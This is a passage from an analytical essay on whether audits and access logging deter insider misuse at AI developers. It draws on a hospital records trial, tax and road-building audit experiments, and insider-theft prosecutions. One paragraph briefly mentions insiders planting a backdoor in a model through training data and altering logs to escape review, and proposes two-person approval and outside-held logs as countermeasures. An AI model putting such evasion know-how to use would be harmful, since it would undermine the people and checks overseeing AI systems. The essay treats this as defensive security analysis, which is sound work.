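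Protenus has a commercial interest in the result. It sells software that monitors access to patient records, and one of the paper's three authors, Nick Culbertson, was its chief executive and co-founder. The trial's registration lists Protenus as the lead sponsor and the company's address as the only location. The paper does not name the monitoring system, but it was very probably the one Protenus sells.

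The reporting is careless too. The paper describes the trial as "nonrandomized" but also states that the centre "randomly selected" the employees who received an email, and the trial is registered as randomised. The paper has no table comparing the two groups' jobs or earlier records, so readers can't check whether the selection produced similar groups. The registered follow-up period is 12 weeks (84 days), but the paper includes repeat offences more than 90 days after the first. The paper's description of the statistics also contains a sentence about Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, evidently left over from another study.

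These flaws make the exact figure of 95% unreliable, but they probably don't explain the whole effect. The groups were nearly equal in size and began on the same days, and only a very large difference between them would produce a gap of 38 percentage points. A more worrying possibility is that some warned employees kept snooping in ways the software didn't flag, such as by asking a colleague who was treating the patient.

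### People whom nobody has caught

No independent replication of the hospital trial appears to have been published. Studies of hospital staff who haven't been caught mostly measure intentions. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records*, surveyed 312 employees at a Taiwanese medical centre and found that those who followed the privacy policy out of habit were more likely to intend to keep following it. The survey did not measure employees' actual behaviour or test whether audits would change it.

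Better evidence comes from studies of tax and public spending. In an experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority to send letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, warning of a 50% or 100% chance of an audit. People who received a letter reported more income, and the 100% warning had the larger effect. The letters made little difference to income that employers and banks had already reported, because taxpayers couldn't hide it.

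In an experiment published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken studied road-building projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4%. Telling some villages in advance that auditors would certainly come reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. However, officials in those villages also gave more of the paid work to relatives, a practice auditors were less likely to object to.

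Both experiments suggest that the threat of an audit can deter people who haven't been accused of anything. The experiments tested warnings that an audit was imminent and very likely, unlike a staff handbook's statement that the company may review activity. The Indonesian result also suggests that some staff would switch to forms of misuse that auditors don't check.

An AI developer could run a similar experiment on its own staff. It could randomly choose half of the teams with access to conversations and tell them that a reviewer will examine every access for the next three months. Independent reviewers who didn't know which teams had been told would then judge a sample of accesses from both halves.

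### Which insiders audits deter

Audits should work best on staff who misuse access out of curiosity, because they gain little and could lose a good career. Audits should also help with carelessness. A researcher who takes a checkpoint home to save time has no strong reason to break the rule, and will probably stop if someone asks about it the next morning.

Logging and audits are much less likely to deter someone who is about to leave, since the threat of dismissal means little to a person with another job. Sharp was interviewing elsewhere when he took his employer's data, and xAI alleges that Xuechen Li copied its files shortly before he resigned. A developer can compensate by removing access to weights when someone gives notice and reviewing their last few months of activity before they leave.

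Anger can also outweigh the fear of being caught. The Justice Department describes an indictment that accuses Muneeb Akhter of deleting about 96 databases of US government information. He allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs about a minute after deleting one of them. A jury convicted his brother Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, and an official presented the case as retaliation for losing a job, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges*. Both brothers had earlier convictions for computer crimes and had received sentences of 39 and 24 months, the Justice Department reports. Neither their earlier punishment nor the logs seem to have deterred them.

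A recruited spy may expect help in escaping, as the Twitter engineer who left for Saudi Arabia perhaps did, which makes punishment seem less likely. Spies can also keep their behaviour normal. Ana Montes, the Cuban spy mentioned earlier, memorised documents that her job entitled her to read and wrote them down at home, so her access would have looked legitimate to any reviewer. Some methods of spying, such as the audio recorder that OpenAI found in its conference room, leave no trace in computer logs.

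Finally, audits can't deter people who expect to go undetected. An engineer who plants a backdoor through training data may make only approved changes and reasonably expect that no reviewer will understand what those changes do. An administrator who controls the log, or an executive who can order someone to alter it, has similar reason to expect that misuse will go unnoticed. For these insiders, making misuse difficult through two-person approval and logs held by outsiders is better than relying on deterrence.

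### What Ding's sentence implies

Linwei Ding received one day less than a year in prison for stealing Google's trade secrets. Other insiders have received far longer sentences. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, got 87 months for selling hacking tools to a Russian broker (Justice Department, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). An employee who sabotaged his company's network got four years (Justice Department, *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*). These crimes differ from Ding's, and Williams' was more dangerous, so the longer sentences don't show that the judge in Ding's case was too lenient.

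Ding's sentence reduces the expected punishment for theft. An engineer who believed there was a one in ten chance of being caught would face an expected 36 days in prison with a sentence like Ding's, and almost nine months with one like Williams'. Someone hoping to found a valuable company might accept 36 days. But Ding also owes restitution and has a criminal record, and the record alone would deter many engineers.

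If the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, the more damaging lesson is that Google searched its records for the uploads only after Ding had promoted his start-up in public. A more discreet thief could conclude that nobody would have looked. Google had no control over Ding's sentence, but it could have made detection much more likely by having someone review large uploads within days.
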